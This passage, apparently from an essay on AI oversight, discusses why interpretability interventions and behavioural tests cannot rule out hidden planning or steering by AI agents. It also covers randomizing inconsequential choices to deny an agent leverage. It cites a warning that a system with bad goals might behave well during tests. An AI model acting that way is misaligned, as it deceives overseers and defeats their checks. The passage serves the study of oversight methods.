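One successful intervention can show that a system plans, but failed interventions, however many, can't rule planning out. Anthropic's researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or their tools had missed the plans. Checking components in groups, as Ma and Rui's result requires, soon becomes impractical because there are about 75 million ways to choose five components from a hundred. Ma and Rui avoided this search by looking for the heads that attended most to the word they knew the information came from, but an inspector looking for an unknown plan has no such starting point.

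Behavioural tests can at best put an upper limit on how often an agent plans. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests reveal no steering, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than one case in a thousand. An agent that makes a million choices could still steer in almost a thousand of them. Even this limit assumes that the tests would detect any steering and that the agent behaves the same way outside them. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with bad goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

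MEG does guarantee a score of zero when the agent's decisions can't affect the outcome. Designers can sometimes arrange this without understanding the agent. If starting a fan one second later makes no difference to the building, a separate device can decide at random whether to delay it. The fans will still disturb the weather, but the agent will no longer have twenty choices a day with which to aim the disturbance. This works only for choices that don't affect the task. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to choose its own words.
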